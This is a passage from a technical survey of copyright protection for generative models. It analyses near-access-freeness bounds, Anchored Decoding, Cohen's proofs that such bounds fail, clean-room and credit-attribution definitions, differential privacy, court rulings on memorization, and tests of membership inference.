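The method also suppresses facts that only the risky model has learned, as Elkin-Koren and colleagues had predicted for NAF in general. On its own, TinyComma described the South Korean singer IU as an American man. With an allowance of 0.5 nats, the combined model got her birthday right but gave her birthplace as Los Angeles. It gave her birthplace as Seoul only at 1 nat. He et al. found that as they raised the allowance, accuracy recovered more slowly for obscure people than for famous ones.

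Defenses outside the NAF line of work usually need a copy of the works they protect. *CopyShield* (Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues, September 2026), a benchmark, lists CP-Fuse but tests three defenses of this other kind, on models that had memorized five public-domain novels. One defense, which subtracts the predictions of a small model trained on the novels, lowered a measure of verbatim copying only from 0.263 to about 0.2. Another, further training on pairs of good and bad answers, lowered it to 0.002, but with Llama 3.1 8B it left 58% of answers to factual questions stuck in repetitive loops. Anchored Decoding doesn't need a copy of the protected works, though these figures can't be compared directly with He and colleagues' results.

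### The formal budget and the measured copying

Anchored Decoding reduces copying, but it is less clear whether the NAF bound contributes to this reduction. One can check by comparing the total budget K with the improbability of a copied passage.

If the safe model gives a passage a probability of e^(−S), a model that always outputs that passage has a KL divergence of exactly S nats from the safe model. The guarantee therefore allows a model to copy the passage every time if K is at least S. In *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, Vijayavallabh (2026) proves that this threshold is the same for the KL and max divergences, and measures S for passages from copyrighted books. For the median 50-token excerpt, S is 159.8 nats, or about 3.2 nats per token.

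Below the threshold, the KL divergence gives a much weaker limit than the max divergence. With K = 100, the max divergence would limit the chance of copying that excerpt to e^(100 − 159.8), about 10^(−26). The KL divergence, which Anchored Decoding uses in its main version, would limit it only to roughly K/S, or 63%, because it bounds only an average.

He and colleagues generated up to 200 tokens, so K is 200 times the allowance. The next table shows K for TinyComma 1.8B with Llama 3.1 70B, along with copying figures averaged over the six measures in He and colleagues' full results.

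| Allowance per token (nats) | Total budget K (nats) | Copying gap closed | Factuality / fluency | Formal limit on copying the excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 100% | 0.10 / 3.14 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 100 | over 99% | 0.24 / 3.52 | 63% |
| 1.5 | 300 | over 99% | 0.48 / 3.86 | none |
| 3 | 600 | 94% | 0.53 / 4.01 | none |
| 5 | 1,000 | 80% | 0.53 / 4.02 | none |
| 10 | 2,000 | 55% | 0.54 / 4.02 | none |

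Of the settings He and colleagues tried, those up to 5 nats per token pass the 75% threshold, and the headline scores of 0.53 and 4.02 come from the 5-nat setting. The total budget at that setting is 1,000 nats, more than six times the amount that would allow the model to copy the excerpt with certainty. At 0.8 nats per token or more, the total budget guarantees nothing about the excerpt. Below that, the output is much closer in quality to that of the weak safe model. Vijayavallabh tested 758 passages of 64 tokens each and found that, at 3 nats per token, the total budget was large enough to allow certain copying of any of them.

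Judging the guarantee by the total budget is harsh for text at the very beginning of an answer, because the budget builds up token by token. After 50 tokens at 1.5 nats per token, the model can have used at most 75 nats, which limits copying of the excerpt at that point to about 47%. At 3 nats per token the limit is 94%, and at 5 nats there is no limit. Even by this more lenient measure, the guarantee is weak where the measured protection is nearly complete, and absent at the headline setting of 5 nats.

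The protection seems to come from how the method rations the budget. Vijayavallabh found that imitating the risky model uses about 0.86 nats per token on ordinary prompts, while copying a novel uses about 3.2. An allowance between these figures leaves ordinary text almost unchanged but soon runs out when the model starts to recite. Across nine pairs of models, near-verbatim copying began once the allowance reached between 0.88 and 1.17 times the nats per token needed to copy the protected text. When he and colleagues made the same total budget available at the start, the trade-off between copying and quality was worse.

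At 5 nats the allowance exceeds the average number of nats that copying uses, so rationing can't be the whole explanation. The deduction for suspicious prompts probably explains much of the rest. In a sample from the opening of Donna Tartt's *The Goldfinch*, every continuation up to an allowance of 10 nats began with a period, as the safe model's did, and then departed from the novel. At 15 nats the model continued with Tartt's words. A deduction of around 10 nats would explain this. It would lower a total of 1,000 nats to 990, which makes no difference to the guarantee, but it would divert the model from the memorized text at the first word.

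A more cautious developer could choose a budget of 1.5 nats, which He and colleagues treat as representative in some of their tests. At that setting, the combined model passed 48.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, against 50.6% for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.8% for TinyComma. They also derive a version for the max divergence, which caps each token's probability at a multiple of the safe model's. This version wrote more fluently for a given level of copying but was less factual. It would not help with the larger budgets, because the threshold at S is the same.

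All these limits concern exact copies of works the safe model has never seen. They are weaker for near-copies, as they were for the 2023 images. Openly licensed data can also include passages from protected works because, as He and colleagues acknowledge, famous quotations can turn up in openly licensed blog posts or forums. If the safe model has learned a passage that way, S is small and no useful budget rules the passage out.

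### Choosing among safe drafts

Vijayavallabh proposes a method whose budget does not grow with the length of the text. It draws n complete answers from the safe model, scores them by any rule, and returns one. The method can return a given answer only if it drew that answer, and the chance of drawing it is at most n times its probability under the safe model. This gives a NAF bound of log n nats in the max divergence. With 64 answers, the bound is 4.16 nats, and the chance of copying the median excerpt at the start of an answer is at most about 10^(−67.6).

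Because the risky model never writes anything, the answer can be no better than the best draft. The largest openly licensed model that passed Vijayavallabh's checks was Comma 7B, which is far weaker than the strongest models of 2026. Drawing the drafts also took about 22 times as much computation as Anchored Decoding on a server that ran only the safe model.

Vijayavallabh tested Anchored Decoding with a budget small enough for the NAF bound to limit copying of a 50-token excerpt. Language-model judges rated its answers no better than single drafts from the safe model, while choosing among drafts was reliably better than using a single one. He et al. report better results for Anchored Decoding, their own method, at 0.5 nats, with a factuality of 0.24 against 0.09 for the safe model. With equal computation, choosing among drafts did worse than Anchored Decoding. With larger budgets, where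 the bound no longer limits copying of the excerpt, the ranking of the two methods depended on the test and on how the risky model was prompted.

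## Proofs of failure and replacement definitions, 2024 to 2026

Cohen proved that a fixed bound k would not prevent copying, a question the VA3 attack had left open. Even with a very small k, a model can leak its whole training set over many prompts. Cohen also proved that CP-Δ, the algorithm that combines two models, can reproduce a training work word for word from a single prompt containing only the work's ideas.

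### Copying from a description

The proof about CP-Δ develops an observation by Thomas Steinke. Cohen takes any ordinary training method and adds a lookup table, which lists each training work under a description of its unprotected ideas. If a prompt matches a description, the model outputs the work listed there. Otherwise it behaves as usual. Asked for advice in rhyme about getting through life, facing fear and loneliness, and being in charge of your actions, such a model could respond with the whole of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*

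CP-Δ splits the data in two, so only one of its models, say q₁, has the book in its table. Given the description, q₁ outputs the book with probability 1 and anything else with probability 0. The other model, q₂, was not trained on the book and would output it with a probability of perhaps 2^(−1000). The smaller of the two probabilities is 2^(−1000) for the book and 0 for every other output. CP-Δ then divides by the sum of these minimums, which is also 2^(−1000), so the combined model outputs the book with probability 1. The geometric mean gives the same result because it is also zero for every other output.

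This is consistent with the 2023 guarantee, which for CP-Δ is only a bound, k_x, that depends on the prompt. On this prompt k_x is 1,000 bits, exactly enough to raise a probability of 2^(−1000) to 1. CP-k would not print the book, but with a threshold below 1,000 bits it would reject every draft and never stop.

When applied to whole texts, CP-Δ fails this way only if one model puts practically all its probability on a single output. Suppose instead that q₁ produces the book 99% of the time, and the other 1% goes to texts that are at least as likely under q₂ as under q₁. Those texts then make up almost all of the combined distribution, and the chance of the book drops to about 2^(−993). When applied token by token, CP-Δ can fail with much less extreme probabilities, as it did on memorized code in the CP-Fuse experiments.

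### Leaking a text a few bits at a time

Cohen shows that a fixed bound is not enough either. The safe model in Cohen's example ignores the prompt and outputs random bits, so it cannot have learned from anyone's work. For k = 8, the leaking model outputs bits 1 to 8 of its training data on prompt 1, bits 9 to 16 on prompt 9, and so on. The safe model produces any given 8-bit string with probability 2^(−8), while the leaking model produces the right one with probability 1. The divergence on each of these prompts is therefore 8 bits, so the leaking model satisfies NAF with k = 8. A user can recover a passage of 8,000 bits, or about 1,000 characters, with 1,000 such prompts.

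The event bound holds for each of these prompts separately, but over 1,000 prompts the factors multiply. The safe model would produce the whole passage by chance with probability 2^(−8000), and multiplying that by 1,000 factors of 2^8 gives a bound of 1.

Lowering k slows the extraction but does not prevent it. For k below 1, the model outputs one bit per prompt, and that bit is correct with probability 2^k/2, which is 53.6% at k = 0.1. The user repeats each prompt and takes the majority answer. By a standard estimate, about 5,300 repetitions per bit at this k, or some 42 million prompts in total, are enough to recover the 8,000-bit passage with 99% probability.

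Both proofs use training algorithms that Cohen designed to leak. They show that a developer can't cite NAF alone as proof that a model won't enable copying, but they don't show how often ordinary training produces a model that satisfies NAF and still enables copying. Ordinary training isn't designed to make a book retrievable through numbered prompts, and Cohen grants that NAF may still give useful protection in many natural settings. Real products don't output random bits, but Cohen notes that a more realistic model could hide the same information in a slight bias in its outputs.

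The more practical worry is that bounds on separate answers add up for ordinary models too. Someone who asks for a novel one page at a time gets a new budget with each request. This also applies to Anchored Decoding, because its fixed budget covers a single answer.

### Blameless users and the clean room

Cohen calls a training algorithm "tainted" if a user who knows only the ideas of a training work can get training data out of the model with probability above 99%. The same strategy must work for every dataset, so the user can't be relying on any work's wording and can't be to blame for the copy. Both of the constructions above are tainted. Cohen argues that a meaningful definition of copyright protection must rule out such algorithms.

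No definition can rule out all copying, since someone who has a book can type it out whatever the model does. Cohen's definition therefore protects only blameless users, those who do not cause the copying themselves. The test of blamelessness borrows from the "clean room" in reverse engineering, where a team builds its own version of a product from a description, without ever seeing the product, so any resemblance to the original comes from independent creation.

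In Cohen's version, the user works with a model trained without any item that stems from some copyrighted work C, including derivatives of it. The user is β-blameless if, for every such C, the user's final product resembles C with probability at most β. The same limit applies to copyrighted works that the data never drew on. A training algorithm is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user copies with probability at most κ when using the real model.

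The clean-room model is the same as NAF's safe model, but NAF compares responses to one prompt, while Cohen compares what the user ends up with after any number of prompts, including prompts based on a work's ideas. Cohen's definition therefore covers both situations in which NAF failed. Cohen proves that a clean algorithm cannot be tainted if authors can express the same ideas in enough ways that don't resemble one another.

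Users may also know protected works from elsewhere. Cohen gives the example of Alice, who is writing a children's book and owns a copy of *Green Eggs and Ham*. She still deserves protection as long as she is careful.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Cohen proves that differentially private training meets this definition if the dataset is golden, meaning that at most one item in it derives from any given copyrighted work. A golden dataset can contain the *Abbey Road* album cover or a parody of it, but not both. It can contain any number of parodies of the *Mona Lisa*, because the painting is out of copyright.

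In a golden dataset, removing everything that stems from C removes at most one item. Differential privacy limits how much one item can change the model, and the same limit applies to anything a user makes with the model. The chance that the user's product resembles C is therefore at most e^ε times the clean-room chance β, plus δ, a small allowance for failure in the usual version of differential privacy. Cohen adds this up over the N copyrighted works from which the data derive, and adds β once more for all other works:

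κ = (e^ε·N + 1)·β + N·δ

If δ is negligible, this is about e^ε·N·β. In Cohen's example, ε = 5 and N = 200,000, so the multiplier e^ε·N is about 3×10^7. Someone writing a wedding toast might accept a 0.1 risk of copying, which requires a β of about 3×10^(−9). Stephen King, writing his next bestseller, might accept a risk of only 10^(−9), which requires a β of about 3×10^(−17).

Cohen prints 10^(−6) and 10^(−15) for these two cases, which is closer to what the formula gives without the factor e^5 (about 148). The difference matters because Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β of 10^(−6) or 10^(−9). At 10^(−9), the theorem limits the risk of copying to about 3%. At 10^(−6), the formula gives 30, so there is no guarantee even for the wedding toast. The guarantee also depends on δ, since at 10^(−5) the term N·δ alone would be 2.

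Cohen considers the factor N far too pessimistic because it adds up the risks for all works, even unrelated ones. A photorealistic bird, for example, will never resemble the Cat in the Hat. Counting only works that share the ideas the user has in mind should give a much smaller number, but Cohen has not proved such a bound.

Even a small violation of the golden condition also greatly weakens the guarantee for the affected work. If two items stem from the same work, the factor for that work rises from e^ε to e^(2ε), or from 148 to about 22,000 at ε = 5. The guarantee still holds for works that meet the condition. A golden dataset normally stays golden, because existing items can't stem from works created later, and expiring copyrights only make the condition easier to meet.

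Building one is harder than removing duplicates, because two items may both derive from a third work that isn't in the data. Cohen suggests commissioning new works with known sources, or requiring suppliers to record what each item derives from.

### Who should pay for a copy

Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless, so blamelessness can't determine who pays when copying happens. Cohen admits having no good explanation for why people can avoid the influence of works they know, beyond observing that they do so every day.

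Cohen proposes a simpler rule, under which the provider pays if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts for both sides could examine the data and testify. OpenAI's terms of June 2025 already promised to cover some copyright claims, but not if the user had modified the output or combined it with other products. Applying such terms can require reconstructing how the user made the work. Cohen's rule places no conditions on the user, and a provider could pass the cost on to a supplier who had promised golden data. The rule is a proposal about liability and does not describe current law.

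Cohen writes that the rule protects users whenever the model might be to blame. That seems to overstate the protection, because at ε = 5 a single permitted copy can multiply a careful user's risk by up to 148, and the user would still have to pay.

### Giving credit instead

NAF and the clean-room definition both limit how much any one work can influence the output. *Credit Attribution and Stable Compression* (Livni, Moran and colleagues, 2024) allows a work to have a large influence as long as the algorithm credits it. Roi Livni and Shay Moran were among the critics who had objected that NAF suppresses lawful borrowing.

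Their algorithm returns an output and a list of the training items it credits. For each item, either the algorithm always credits it, or the outputs from runs that don't credit it are distributed almost as if the item had never been in the data. The two distributions must be close in both directions, as in differential privacy, with parameters ε and δ. An algorithm that never credits anything must therefore be differentially private.

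Under this definition, a model could draw heavily on Jay Robert Nash's theory about John Dillinger, as long as it credited Nash's book each time. NAF also compares a model with one that never saw the work, but it limits differences in only one direction and makes no exception for credited works. Credit lets users see which works influenced the output, so they can check whether the use is lawful, ask for permission or pay, but it does not make copying legal.

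Livni and colleagues prove their results for classifiers, which sort items into two categories, and do not test generative models. One example is the support vector machine, which separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Only the points at the edge of the gap determine its position. If the algorithm credits those points, removing any other point changes nothing, so ε and δ are both zero.

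Livni and colleagues show that this kind of exact attribution is possible for every learnable classification problem, and that the number of credited examples grows only with the logarithm of the dataset's size. This result lets the choice of credited examples depend freely on the data. If that choice must itself be differentially private, an algorithm can learn only what a differentially private algorithm could, unless the number of examples it credits is at least proportional to 1 divided by its error rate.

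### Copies inside the model

A copy stored in a model may matter legally even if no user ever sees it. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue that a model has memorized a work if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model, by any means. They argue that such a model is itself a "copy" under US copyright law, but take no position on whether it infringes. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that, if they are right, making the model or downloading its weights reproduces the work, although fair use may excuse this. Haviv and colleagues object that reconstructing training data through an attack does not necessarily show that the model contains a copy. Courts also disagree. *Nach Erfolg gegen OpenAI* (2026) reports that GEMA, a German collecting society for music, won a case against OpenAI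 and then, in July 2026, one against the music generator Suno. In the Suno case, a Munich court held that memorization in the model is reproduction. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), this contradicts the English High Court's ruling in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Getty failed to persuade the High Court that Stability AI had infringed its copyright, and has taken the question to the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

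Saha, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Access–Similarity Lens*, ask what a plaintiff could prove from the model itself. They turn the two legal elements, access and similarity, into games. In the access game, the developer flips a coin to decide whether the training data will include works that share protected expression with C. The plaintiff, who knows C and the rest of the data, examines the model and must decide whether those works were included. In the similarity game, the plaintiff tries to reconstruct C from the model and some partial knowledge, such as a caption. A model is well protected if no method wins either game often. For the access game, this counts only methods that rarely accuse a developer wrongly.

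For any fixed k above zero, Saha and colleagues construct a training algorithm whose models satisfy NAF while the plaintiff wins both games almost every time. Like Cohen's algorithms, theirs is designed to leak. It adapts Cohen's biased bits so that the model leaks one particular work when the prompt contains that work's description.

They also tested ordinary models, fine-tuning Llama2-7B on mathematics abstracts or stories and Stable Diffusion v1.4 on Pokémon or LAION-mi pictures, with 1,000 training items in each case. For the access game, they used the model's scores for a text or picture to guess whether it was in the fine-tuning data. The table shows the share of training items they detected when they wrongly flagged 1% of the other items, compared with the 1% that random guessing would detect.

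| Protection | Math abstracts | Stories | Pokémon | LAION-mi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2% | 83.0% | 70.5% | 4.0% |
| CP-k, 75% of outputs accepted | 81.2% | 78.2% | 73.9% | 6.2% |
| CP-k, 50% accepted | 78.4% | 69.8% | 76.2% | 7.5% |
| CP-k, 25% accepted | 82.7% | 68.3% | 79.1% | 11.2% |
| DP training, ε = 50 | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| DP training, ε = 5 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.8% |

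Stricter CP-k filtering barely reduced detection, while differentially private (DP) training reduced it almost to the level of guessing. The LAION-mi figures are too noisy to conclude much from, but the difference is clearer at a 10% false positive rate, where detection was 48% without protection and 12.5% with DP training at ε = 5.

CP-k's poor result is unsurprising because the attack uses the model's internal scores, while CP-k only filters outputs and leaves the weights unchanged. Vyas and colleagues never claimed to protect the weights.

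The similarity tests are closer to NAF's guarantee because their attacker works from outputs. Saha and colleagues gave each model the target's original prompt, drew ten outputs, and compared the target with the output that looked most like memorized material. CP-k's acceptance rate barely affected their success on pictures. For text, the strictest filtering reduced reconstruction somewhat but did not prevent it. Their success was much lower against the models trained with DP.

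However, even the strictest filter in these tests accepted a quarter of all outputs. In the VA3 experiments, a filter that accepted only 5% stopped nearly all copying of Pokémon pictures when the model had a single try at each original caption. The new results therefore show that loose filtering does little, but they don't test stricter filtering. Like Li and colleagues, Saha and colleagues fixed the acceptance rate rather than the threshold k.

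The formal guarantee cannot explain why DP training did so well. Saha and colleagues prove that it limits the detection rate to e^ε times the rate of wrong accusations, plus δ. With ε = 5 and 1% wrong accusations, that limit is about 1.48, which rules out nothing because a rate cannot exceed 1, and at ε = 50 the limit is far higher. Part of the improvement may come from shorter training. The DP Llama models made 10 passes over the data and the others made 25, while the DP Stable Diffusion models made 25 and the others 50. The guarantee also covers only the fine-tuning data, not anything the two base models had already memorized.

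Quality fell modestly. At ε = 5, the fluency rating for stories dropped from 3.86 to 3.58, and an automatic quality score for Pokémon pictures dropped from 0.81 to 0.73.
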